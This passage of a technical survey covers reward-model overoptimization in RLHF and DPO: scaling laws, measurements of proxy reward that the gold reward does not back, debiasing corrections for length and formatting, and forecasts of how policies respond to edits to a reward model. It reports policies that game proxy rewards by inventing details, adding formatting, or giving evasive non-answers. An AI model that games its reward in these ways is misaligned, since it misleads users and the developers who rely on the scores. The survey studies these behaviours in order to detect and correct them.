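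More preference data also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, though less regularly than size did. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. At 2,000, their loss was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times gave a loss of 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. The 2,000-comparison threshold probably reflects the GPT-3 models of the time, since current base models can learn a good deal from 3,000 comparisons.

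Policy size made little difference, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

### Why unlimited data would not be enough

More comparisons helped, but *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why even an unlimited number may not solve the problem. Suppose developers collect unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's answers and find the reward model that fits them best. After the first training steps, the policy writes different answers, and a different reward model would fit those best. The original one now gives the wrong direction for improvement.

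Statisticians call this covariate shift under misspecification. The inputs change while the rule people use to judge them stays the same (covariate shift), and no setting of the model's parameters reproduces that rule everywhere (misspecification). For example, if quality rises with length up to 300 words and then falls, a straight line fitted to answers of 50 to 250 words will slope upward, and a million more answers in that range won't change that. A more flexible model could fit the decline, but it would still need data from answers longer than 300 words.

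### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that overoptimization also occurs in DPO, even though no reward model scores the policy's new answers. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which put the same score difference into other loss functions. They used seven values of the KL coefficient β to let the policies move different distances from the reference policy. GPT-4 then compared the policies' summaries with those in the dataset.

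The win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell for all three methods, although the largest model showed little or no decline with IPO. The policies with the loosest KL constraints often reached their highest win rates after a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the form of his best-of-n curve, fitted them about equally well, so the data don't show which of the two patterns DPO follows.

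The score that DPO fits also works as a reward model, so its accuracy can be measured by how often it ranks held-out pairs correctly. Among models of the same size, this accuracy was not visibly related to the quality of their summaries. The score also depended more closely on length in smaller models and in those kept near the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features. When they penalized length during training, the win rate still rose and then fell, and the decline may have been worse.

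Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to DPO's loss, which depends only on score differences, so the probabilities of both answers in a pair can fall together without changing it. The lost probability has to go to other answers, and the data contain nothing about those. In their simplest example, there are three possible answers. One annotator prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has seen the third. If the reference policy gives the first two equal probability, any new policy that does the same minimizes the loss, whether it gives them 50% each or gives them 1% each and the third answer 98%. They also trained a small network on a single preference pair in an artificial task, and all three methods moved a large share of the probability to sequences that were not in the data.

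### How far preference data can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the policy may spend, the achievable gain in gold reward grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

They start by making the simplifying assumption that the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m draws is then about σ·√(2 log m) above the average, so each doubling of m adds less than the one before.

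M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers. The data contain no information about any others, which therefore have average expected quality. Even with perfect use of the labels, the policy can do no better than pick the best of 2M answers, which gives a gain that scales as √(log M). The KL budget also limits how many answers the policy can choose between. Picking the best of n draws uses roughly log n nats, so a budget of K nats allows a choice among about e^K answers, and the gain scales as √K. The smaller of these two limits determines the gain.

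Under this law, the gain grows slowly with the number of comparisons, M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%, and doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power. The law also implies that developers should increase K in step with log M, because a smaller K leaves some of the data unused and a larger K adds no further gain.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192 (about 8 nats), and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A line in log M fit almost as well (99.0%), and slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy.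 With larger proxies and clean labels, √(log M) fit better. The results are therefore strong evidence that gains grow very slowly with data, but weaker evidence for the square root.

The experiments also reweighted sampled answers by exp(score/β) instead of training a policy. Each peak is the best point on the gold curve, so the law describes the outcome for a developer who knows when to stop optimizing.

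In the simplified world, gold reward levels off and never falls. The ideal proxy there gives every unfamiliar answer an average score, so optimization doesn't push the policy toward those answers. The reward models in Gao's experiments and the robot tasks gave some unfamiliar answers very high scores, and the policies optimized against them got worse.

### How much of the gain is real

The most detailed recent measurements come from Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They borrow the economists' term "rent" for proxy reward that gold reward doesn't back. Both rewards are in standard deviations, so one can compare their gains directly:

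unbacked share = 1 − (gain in gold reward) / (gain in proxy reward)

If proxy reward rises by 2 and gold reward by 1.2, the unbacked share of the proxy gain is 40% (0.8 of 2). A share above 100% means quality has fallen.

The policies and proxies come from three families of small open models, Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2, with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Each family's starting policy wrote two answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and the gold reward labelled pairs of these answers. All the proxies were trained on pairs from this pool, so differences between them can't come from different training answers. With equal data, the Qwen proxy was clearly the most accurate, so Wang and colleagues trained another version of it on only 3,000 pairs. That version and the Llama proxy trained on 20,000 pairs both ranked 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly.

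The gold reward is the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, so that neither family defines quality alone. It does not favor longer answers, since the shorter answer wins 55.6% of the training pairs. Judges from a fourth family, Google's Gemma 4, agreed with it on about 86% of test pairs.

Wang and colleagues then optimized policies with best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n went up to n = 256, a KL divergence of at most 4.5 nats. Reinforcement learning ran for 600 steps with a KL penalty of β = 0.005. They trained each of two policies (Qwen and Llama) against each of the two matched proxies. After 600 steps, 41% to 66% of the proxy gain was unbacked. In one run with the Qwen policy and the Qwen proxy, the unbacked share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. Gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed level while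 proxy reward kept rising, so almost all of the later proxy gain was unbacked.

Gold reward fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak to the end of training, whereas it collapsed in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues had set to zero in their main experiments. This is plausible, since by step 600 the Qwen policies were more than 110 nats from their starting point, so the penalty subtracted over half a standard deviation from their reward. Gold reward also fell more in an exploratory run with a fifth of the usual penalty, by 0.067 compared with at most 0.007 in runs with stronger penalties. But 0.067 is still a small drop, so the penalty may not be the whole explanation.

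Training proxies on more preference data reduced the unbacked share. With best-of-64, the share averaged over all nine combinations of policy and proxy was 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 preference pairs, 0.25 for 20,000 and 0.17 for 80,000. Whether the policy and proxy came from the same family mattered far less. Proxies scored answers from their own family 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations too high, but this bonus existed before optimization and hardly changed during it. The results on data size come from best-of-n, which stays close to the answers the proxies learned from, so more data might not help as much after 600 steps of reinforcement learning.

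### Equal accuracy, different errors

The two matched proxies were equally accurate and led to similar unbacked shares for a given policy (41% and 43% for the Qwen policy, 61% and 66% for the Llama policy). This fits Gao and colleagues' weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss hold up equally well against optimization, though the policies trained on the two proxies behaved in opposite ways.

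Wang and colleagues asked the policies 300 questions about things that don't exist, such as the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". An honest answer would be that the policy can't verify the law. They also asked 300 ordinary factual questions.

| Policy | Proxy | Unbacked share | Answer length, in tokens | Invents details | Leaves factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (start) | – | about 220 | 83% | 10% |
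| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 420 | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 847 | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | None (start) | – | about 220 | 95% | 21% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 308 | 100% | 10% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 553 | 30% | 98% |

The policies trained on the Qwen proxy invented details almost every time. Those trained on the Llama proxy mostly stopped answering and instead explained how to look up the answer. The Llama policy trained on the Llama proxy answered only 2% of the factual questions correctly, down from 35%, although it would look more honest if judged only on the invented laws.

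The proxies' scores explain the difference. On the starting policies' answers, the Qwen proxy scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty, while the gold reward scored them at least 0.8 below it. The Llama proxy scored the two about equally on the Qwen policy's starting answers, but after reinforcement learning it scored that policy's invented answers about half a standard deviation below the others. The Llama proxy's parameters had not changed, so a test on the starting answers would have missed this gap.

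By contrast, training barely changed how often the policies sycophantically agreed with a user's wrong answer. Both proxies gave about the same score to answers that agreed and answers that didn't, although the gold reward was 0.40 to 1.43 lower for agreement. The odds rule predicts no change when scores are equal, so this kind of error persists, but optimization doesn't make it more common.

General-purpose fixes did not remove these errors. A length penalty and an ensemble of the two proxies both lowered judged quality, but frequently checking the gold reward during training raised it.

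### Selecting answers and learning to write them

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning use the same scores but reach different answers. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that best-of-n can only return what the starting policy writes within n draws, whereas weight updates can make a very rare behavior common. Suppose one answer in 100,000 has a feature that the proxy overrates. With n = 256, best-of-n would draw such an answer for about one prompt in 400. Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs drew 512 answers per step, about 307,000 in all, so even an unchanged policy would produce about three such answers. Training on each one makes similar answers more likely in later steps.

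At a KL divergence of 4 nats from the initial policy, reinforcement learning had a smaller unbacked share than best-of-n in three of the four pairings, and in one of them gold reward rose more than proxy reward. This comparison doesn't settle which method is safer, because equal KL divergence doesn't mean equal optimization. But 4 nats is close to the limit for best-of-256, while the reinforcement learning runs ended at 112 to 261 nats.

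Formatting is the clearest example of what the policies learned during optimization. Wang and colleagues stripped the headings, bullets and bold type from each answer, left the words unchanged, and rescored it with both the proxy and the gold reward. If the gap between the two scores shrank, the proxy had rewarded the formatting more than the gold reward did. With the Qwen policy and the Qwen proxy, formatting accounted for 35% of the unbacked reward after 600 steps of reinforcement learning, but none of it under best-of-n.

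The same measure was −20% at step 100, so formatting then added more to the gold reward than to the proxy reward. Since the proxy was frozen, the reversal must have come from changes in the policy's answers. An audit of the starting policy's answers, or even of the best 1 in 256, would have found no sign that this proxy over-rewarded formatting.

The effect depended heavily on the pairing of policy and proxy. Formatting accounted for 8% of the unbacked reward when the Llama policy trained on the Qwen proxy, and for at most 4% with the Llama proxy. The eight features that Wang and colleagues could remove by rule, including disclaimers and lists of resources, together explained only 6% to 30%. Growth in length was associated with another 14% to 30%, part of which overlaps with formatting. At least half of the unbacked reward therefore came from something else, such as the invented details and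 the evasive answers.

Larger public models show a similar rise in formatting. In three series with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3), the share of formatted answers rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during preference optimization, then stayed level in the final stage, which rewards only answers that a program can check. These figures don't measure whether the formatting was useful.

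Wang and colleagues had not trained their proxies to ignore formatting. The proxies' scores happened not to depend on formatting for the starting policy's answers, and this invariance disappeared during reinforcement learning. An invariance that developers train deliberately might last longer.

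## Does a neutralized feature stay neutral during optimization?

Several groups have trained or edited reward models to ignore a chosen feature, then used them to train policies or select answers. Some of these corrections worked. Others worked on the answers used to fit them but failed or reversed on the answers compared during policy training or selection.

### Methods tested with reinforcement learning

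ODIN, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues published in 2024, was one of the first such methods. Its reward model has two output layers on one shared network, and the sum of their outputs is trained to predict the recorded preferences. Training also ties one output to answer length and keeps the other uncorrelated with it, so that the length output captures the annotators' preference for long answers. Developers then discard the length output and optimize the policy on the quality output alone. In the Crome experiments, policies trained with ODIN gave answers about half as long as those trained with an ordinary reward model, although these policies were trained with DPO rather than reinforcement learning.

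A score can be uncorrelated with length and still depend on it. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, therefore use mutual information, which is zero only if two quantities are statistically independent. Their method, DIR, adds a small network that takes the reward model's internal representation of both answers in a pair and predicts a nuisance feature, such as whether the winner is the longer answer. The loss is

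−log σ(r_winner − r_loser) + λ · I, with I = E[log q(b | H)] − E[log q(b′ | H)]

Here H is the internal representation, b is the feature of that pair, b′ is the feature of a randomly drawn pair, and q is the probability that the small network assigns. Suppose the winner is longer in half of the pairs and the network always gives the right answer a probability of 90%. The first average is then −0.11, the second is −1.20, and I is about 1.1. If the representation contains no information about length, the network can do no better than 50%, and I is zero. Training alternates between improving the network's predictions and changing the reward model to make them fail. A score computed from a representation with no information about length can't depend on length.

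Li and colleagues tested DIR on length, sycophancy and formatting. They report that it reduced all three biases and that policies trained with it did better on a range of benchmarks. But the penalty applies only to the preference pairs, and only to what the small network can detect in them. Like the MMD penalty, it can also suppress real differences in quality that correlate with length.

In DPO, a score that looks neutral on the training data can be biased on the policy's answers. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Park and colleagues, in which the score that DPO fits correlated only weakly with length on the preference data but substantially on the trained policy's answers. Adding a length penalty to the loss made the answers shorter, but length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in the score on the policy's own answers in 11 of 12 penalized settings.

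A penalty that counts tokens doesn't have this problem, because it works the same way on every new answer. In a reinforcement learning experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, such a penalty cut the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, but it also had side effects on other features.

### A correction that fails within prompts

Developers can also correct a reward model after training it. Huang and colleagues (2025) collect scores for many answers, fit a smooth curve of score against length, and subtract the curve from every score. Lamparth and colleagues retested this calibration on four leading reward models and an older one built on DeBERTa. They fitted the curve on one set of AlpacaEval prompts, then used the corrected scores for best-of-64 selection on 512 others. A one-billion-parameter Llama model wrote all the answers.

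The calibration worked across all answers pooled together, reducing the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the results were very different. The win rates below are adjusted for length and measured against the uncorrected reward model's choices, so 50% means no change. The last two columns show results for a second correction, a linear probe.

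| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, uncorrected | After calibration | Win rate, calibration | After linear probe | Win rate, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.005 | 54.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | −0.011 | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.087 | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | 0.032 | 51.7% |
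| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | 0.041 | 51.8% |

After calibration, all four leading reward models favored shorter answers within a prompt. The AllenAI model had also done so before calibration, but the three Skywork models had favored longer ones.

Suppose a reward model scores essays higher than trivia answers, and essays are longer. Across all answers, 100 extra words might go with 0.5 extra points, but among answers to the same prompt, they might go with only 0.1. Subtracting 0.5 points per 100 words removes the overall relationship between length and score, but leaves a penalty of 0.4 points per 100 words among answers to the same prompt. A policy can't choose its prompts, so it can't gain from the difference between essays and trivia, but it does respond to the penalty.

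On the GSM8K maths problems, the calibration had the opposite effect. After it, all five reward models favored longer answers within a prompt, and the four leading ones depended on length more than before. Harder problems probably get longer answers and lower scores, so the fitted curve slopes downward and subtracting it raises the scores of longer answers. Average accuracy fell from 62.1% to 61.2%, mostly because the AllenAI model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

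The effects on AlpacaEval win rates were small, ranging from 1.8 points below parity to 1.2 above it. Lamparth and colleagues also kept the calibration at one fixed strength, although Huang and colleagues allow users to tune it. Still, the change in direction is clear. The correction failed because it targeted the wrong comparison, not because a policy had drifted, since the same language model wrote both the test answers and the answers used to produce the curve.

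The linear probe comes from Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*. It looks for length inside the reward model. They average the model's last internal state over verbose answers, subtract the average over concise ones, and scale the difference to a vector p of length 1. For each answer they then replace the internal state h with

h − (p · h) p

If the reward model's last layer is linear, this removes exactly the part of the score that comes from the direction p. The direction for the AlpacaEval test came from comparing long and short answers to the same prompt, which is also what selection compares.

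The probe brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero for all five reward models and raised the win rate for four. For the AllenAI model, the correlation nearly vanished but the win rate fell to 46.2%, the worst result in the table. On GSM8K, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, almost entirely because of the old DeBERTa model. These results are encouraging but not an independent check, since the two papers share their lead authors and these figures. Best-of-64 also stays close to the starting model, so the probe has not been tested on the kind of answers that long reinforcement learning produces.

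### Why a neutral score can still move the feature

How a feature responds to a change in the score follows from the formula for the optimal policy. Suppose developers add a small correction Δr to the score. Answers whose score rises become more probable, so the average of any feature f moves toward the values that those answers have:

change in average f ≈ Cov(f, Δr) / β

The covariance is taken among answers to the same prompt and then averaged over prompts. A feature f moves whenever it varies together with something the score depends on, even if the score doesn't depend on f itself.

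Suppose length and expressed confidence are normally distributed, with a correlation of −0.4 because hedging makes answers longer. Both are measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. The reward model gives length a weight of 0.5 and confidence 0.3, with β = 1. Lamparth and colleagues show that in this setting the optimal policy keeps the same spread and correlations but shifts the averages by Σw/β, where Σ is the covariance matrix and w is the list of weights. Length therefore rises by 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.38, and confidence by 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10.

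| Correlation | Weight on length | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| −0.4 | 0 | −0.12 | 0.30 |
| +0.4 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| +0.4 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

With the weight on length at zero, the score is invariant to length, but answers still become shorter than the reference policy's because the score rewards confidence and confident answers tend to be short. Keeping the average length unchanged would require a weight of 0.12 on length. Developers generally can't have both a score that is invariant to a feature and a policy that keeps the feature at its original average.

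The effect on the other feature depends on the sign of the correlation. At −0.4, the reward for length had been limiting the shift in confidence, and removing it triples that shift. At +0.4, the two rewards had been reinforcing each other, so removing one makes both shifts smaller.

Removing a feature also changes how much scores vary, which acts like a change in β. In the example with correlation −0.4, the standard deviation of the score falls from 0.47 to 0.30. If the training software rescales rewards to a fixed standard deviation, as many implementations do, it multiplies the corrected score by about 1.56. The shifts then become −0.19 for length and 0.47 for confidence.

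The example's constant weights make it more favorable than a real case, where a neural network's response to length can change on the answers that the optimized policy writes.

### Forecasting 54 training runs

In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the covariance rule by making known changes to a reward model. They reused the Qwen proxy with 3,000 training pairs from *Rent-Seeking Language Models* and six Qwen policies that had trained against it for 600 steps. Answers from these policies averaged about 16.5 headers and bold phrases and 15.5 list markers.

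The researchers measured how much the proxy rewards a feature by the average drop in score when they deleted the feature and left every other character unchanged. To change this amount, they retrained the proxy on its original pairs plus about 3,000 new ones. Most of the new pairs contain an answer and a copy with one feature removed: headers and bold type, list markers, a closing summary, or a list of resources. If Δ is the old proxy's score for the answer minus its score for the copy, the training label is σ(Δ + δ) instead of σ(Δ). With δ = 4, a pair that the old proxy scored equally gets a 98% label in favor of the answer with the feature. They also trained a placebo model on the same pairs with δ = 0 throughout, to separate the effect of δ from the effect of retraining.

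Eight edited reward models combined higher and lower rewards for the four features. With the placebo, there were nine reward models for each of six policies, giving 54 runs of 200 steps each. Before any run, Wang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 200 prompts, scored them with every reward model, and fixed two forecasts. The first was the covariance between each feature and the change in score. The second used only the changes in those rewards and how the features vary together.

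In runs with two of the edited models, 48% and 30% of answers grew until they hit the length limit, and Wang and colleagues excluded these under a rule set in advance. For the other six, they looked at the direction of change in the four edited features. In 20 of these 24 cases the covariance forecast had the same sign for all six policies, and all 20 forecasts were correct. To measure how well the sizes matched, they used

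1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared changes)

for headers, list markers and length. The covariance forecast explained 82% and the price forecast 50%. These figures involve some fitting, because a scale factor for each feature came from the runs themselves. A single shared factor gave the covariance forecast the same 82%, and putting the two excluded models back in gave 83%, against 15% for prices.

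Most of the difference came from length, where the covariance forecast explained 84% and the forecast from feature rewards explained 7%. No one had deliberately changed the reward for length. When one model reduced the rewards for headers, list markers and summaries, answers became 1.28 standard deviations longer than with the placebo, although the forecast from feature rewards was for shorter answers. Retraining had also changed the scores of long answers, and only the covariance with the whole change in score captured this.

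The covariance rule also predicted the effects of ordinary reward model upgrades. Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy with each of three other reward models, two trained on more data and one from another model family. With the scale factors fixed at their values from the earlier runs, the rule correctly predicted all seven consistent directions and explained 66% of the change. Formatting, length and the gold reward rose under all three upgrades, so an increase in a nuisance feature does not always mean worse answers.

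The forecast predicts quality less reliably. Wang and colleagues applied the same covariance to the part of the proxy reward that the gold reward doesn't support. After 20 to 30 steps, it ranked the six edited models with a rank correlation of 0.94. By the end of the runs, the correlation had fallen to −0.77, although the forecasts for formatting and length still held. The three upgrades kept their order. Anyone choosing among the six edits after a 30-step trial run would have picked the wrong one.

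The policies also moved much less than the formula for the optimum implies. At β = 0.005, the formula multiplies the covariance by 200, but the fitted factors were between 41 and 49. In 18 further runs with higher rewards for formatting, cutting β to a quarter of its value multiplied the final change by 1.9 instead of 4. The policies behaved as if the KL penalty were about 0.0065 larger than the β that was set. In a later test, this extra amount was 0.0029 after rewards were raised and zero after they were lowered, so developers can't account for it by adding a constant to β.

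### Planted changes on an optimized policy's answers

Wang and colleagues used the same reward models to measure each planted change in reward twice, once on answers from a policy before reinforcement learning and once on answers from the six optimized policies. For list markers, the changes shrank to between 21% and 59% of their original size on the optimized answers. One model lowered the reward for list markers by 0.94 standard deviations on the pre-optimization answers but by only 0.20 on the optimized ones. The changes for headers and bold type kept at least 80% of their size in six of the eight models and a little under two thirds in the other two.

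The same shrinkage could undo a correction meant to neutralize a feature. Suppose a reward model adds 0.9 to the score for list markers, and training introduces an offset of −0.9. The two cancel on ordinary answers, but on the optimized policy's answers the offset might be only −0.3. Lists would then raise the score again unless the original effect had shrunk by as much.

The correction's effect may shrink because of diminishing returns. On optimized answers, the original proxy's score fell by 0.174 when Wang and colleagues deleted headers and bold type, and by 0.028 when they deleted list markers. Deleting both lowered it by 0.485, which is 2.4 times the sum of the separate drops. Either kind of formatting partly substitutes for the other, so removing the lists from an answer full of headers hardly changes the score. If this explanation is right, the correction is intact, but list markers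 now add little to the score for it to correct.

This account doesn't fully fit the results. If the edited model and the placebo have the same diminishing returns, subtracting one model's formatting effect on reward from the other's cancels them, and the planted change should keep its size. For the account to hold, diminishing returns must weaken the edit itself. A general saturation with formatting would do that, but it should also have weakened the header changes, most of which survived. The remaining shrinkage may be a failure to generalize from the training pairs, whose answers came from policies before reinforcement learning. Deleting both kinds of formatting at once and comparing the edited models with the placebo would help separate these explanations.

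The effect of an edit can also grow or reverse during training. In the main experiment, the two edited models that lowered the reward for headers reduced headers by 2.7 and 2.1 times the forecast amount. Models that raised the reward produced 0.5 to 0.95 times the forecast change. Wang and colleagues then trained one reward model to give higher rewards for headers and list markers, and another to give rewards lower by the same amount. They ran both against three policies for 400 steps and recomputed the covariances on the final answers.

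With the reward model edited to reward formatting more, the incentive to add formatting fell to 0.68 times its starting value at β = 0.02, about the same as on the placebo policy's answers. With the reward model edited to reward formatting less, the incentive to remove formatting grew to 2.08 times its starting value at the same β. At β = 0.005, where the policy could move further, the incentive to remove formatting changed sign for all three policies. The edited reward model now favored formatting relative to the placebo, about twice as strongly as it had opposed it at the start. These policies still used less formatting than the placebo policies, but the reduction was only about half the forecast.

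This is the most direct evidence that a correction can turn into its opposite while the reward model's parameters stay fixed. It comes from an exploratory analysis of small models, and the cause of the sign change is unknown. The final answers were 110 to 170 tokens longer than the placebo policy's, so the edited model was scoring a different kind of text. Wang and colleagues recommend repeating the covariance calculation at a checkpoint during training, which requires only new samples and scores from the two reward models.

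### When indifference goes too far

A correction can also work as designed and still make answers worse. Some of the relationship between length and score is legitimate, because a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs. Lamparth and colleagues call it overcorrection when true quality falls and no other nuisance feature replaces the corrected one.

How a neutralized feature drifts during optimization depends on the kind of invariance. If the reward is strictly invariant to length, adding 100 words of filler to a good answer doesn't change its score, so optimization doesn't favor the clean version over the padded one. If the filler contains one confident phrase that the reward model favors, the padded version scores higher, with no length penalty to offset the gain. The MMD penalty evens out scores across lengths, so if many short answers are incomplete, the reward model has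 to overrate them. An answer that breaks off halfway may then keep points it should lose for missing content.

ODIN's approach also has this weakness. According to Lamparth and colleagues, a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues tested separate outputs for length and quality, as well as training data balanced for length. Both methods reduced the correlation between score and length, but they also lowered accuracy on human preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer answer.

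Some newer reward models have overcorrected for length bias. Fein and colleagues tested this on maths problems, where a longer solution is still either right or wrong. They had a language model expand correct solutions from an average of 171 words to 477 without changing the result, then checked how often each reward model preferred them to an incorrect solution of ordinary length. The old DeBERTa model favored the expanded solutions. Several of the newer models, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, more often chose a concise wrong answer over a long correct one. The linear probe reduced the bias in both directions.

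The strength of a correction can determine whether optimization increases or decreases the feature. In a September 2026 study with a frozen critic, the change in answer length went from −35.2% to +33.6% as debiasing strength increased. Lamparth and colleagues suggest removing only a fraction of the feature's weight, optimizing a policy at each of several fractions, and plotting true quality against the fraction. If some fraction produces better quality than the uncorrected reward model does, full removal went too far and a weaker correction will help. If none does, the feature probably carried information about quality that the reward model needed.

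## Does the policy turn to other features instead?

Correcting a reward model to remove the reward for one nuisance feature can also change other features of the answers. If another nuisance feature changes and true quality does not improve, Lamparth and colleagues call the result bias substitution. If another nuisance feature changes but quality improves, they call it a contaminated success. If quality falls and the other nuisance features don't change, the result is the overcorrection described in the previous section.

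Substitution requires nuisance features that are correlated with each other and that each carry some information about quality, so that reward models learn to reward them. Length and confidence fit this description. Language models tend to write longer answers when uncertain, because they hedge. Reward models often score an answer higher when it states higher confidence, and some score a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one. A reward for length partly offsets this penalty for hedging, so removing the length reward increases the net penalty.

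By the covariance rule, subtracting a reward of a points per standard deviation of length moves the average of another feature by

−ρ · a / β

standard deviations, where ρ is that feature's correlation with length. Lamparth and colleagues describe substitution as optimization pressure that moves to another feature, but confidence can also rise just because short answers contain fewer hedges, without earning the policy any reward.

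### A length penalty and its side effects

Their main experiment used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The policy was Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, and the reward model was the Skywork Llama 8B model from the calibration tests. Each run took 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, with four answers per prompt and β = 0.02. The reward was

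reward model score − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. Lamparth and colleagues trained four policies at each value, using different random seeds.

They tested the policies on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, which require a written answer, and asked for the probability that each answer was correct. They also used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. To measure sycophancy, they pushed back on each policy's answers to factual questions and counted how often it switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

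| Measure | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Confidence ranks a correct answer above a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned after pushback | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

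At λ = 8, the policy was more confident and more often wrong, and its confidence predicted correctness less well. MMLU accuracy and sycophancy did not change significantly. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

The penalty must have caused the damage, at least over 600 steps, because the policies trained without it (λ = 0) on the same prompts and with the same reward model stayed at the starting model's level of accuracy and confidence. Without these runs, reinforcement learning itself might have explained the damage, since some earlier work suggests that it makes answers more assertive.

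The control doesn't show how the penalty widened the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which grew from 0.24 to 0.43. About four fifths of that growth came from the fall in accuracy. Stating a probability of 84% instead of 80% doesn't make a policy get more trivia questions wrong, so the loss of accuracy needs another explanation. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether the penalized policies refused to answer more often. They consider this unlikely, partly because the grader compared answers with the known correct ones, but a refusal would also fail that comparison. They also did not test whether the reward model's scores depended more on stated confidence for the penalized policies' answers. For this test, they suggest regressing the scores on confidence within each prompt while controlling for length.

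The size of the loss is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 is 0.29 to 0.52. With 1,000 questions, random sampling of questions accounts for only about 0.03 on either side, so most of the spread must come from differences between the four training runs. Some runs probably lost far more accuracy than others.

### A penalty is not a trained invariance

This experiment subtracted a fixed length penalty from the score without changing the reward model. A reward model that was invariant to length would not raise or lower the score for a caveat's extra words. At λ = 8, the penalty for a 12-token caveat lowers the score by almost a full point, whether or not the reader needs the caveat.

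The length penalty was also not matched to the reward model's preference for length, which was weak in the calibration tests. At λ = 4, answers were about as long as the starting model's, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were within or near the margin of error. The clear damage appeared at λ = 8, where answers were 22 tokens shorter than the starting model's. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effects of pushing length down than about the effects of making a reward model indifferent to it.

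Retraining a reward model to ignore length also changes how it scores other features. In the previous section's example with a correlation of −0.4, subtracting the length term tripled the policy's shift in confidence, from 0.10 to 0.30. Suppose developers instead fit a new reward model to the same preferences without letting it use length. Confident answers in the data tend to be short, so they lost some comparisons they would otherwise have won. The weight on confidence therefore falls from 0.3 to 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10, where 0.5 was the weight on length. The policy's confidence then shifts by 0.10, as it did before the correction.

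This holds for every remaining feature in the linear model, because the refitted score has the same covariance with each of them as the old score. The result requires small score differences and training answers with the same feature correlations as the reference policy's answers. Real reward models will meet these conditions only roughly, but the example shows why a trained invariance need not have the side effects of a penalty.

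### The precedent from image classifiers

If the correlation in this example is +0.4 instead, the refitted reward model raises the weight on confidence from 0.3 to 0.5, because confidence now also serves as a proxy for the first feature. Researchers had already found this pattern in image classifiers, which often use shortcuts such as the background to recognize an object.

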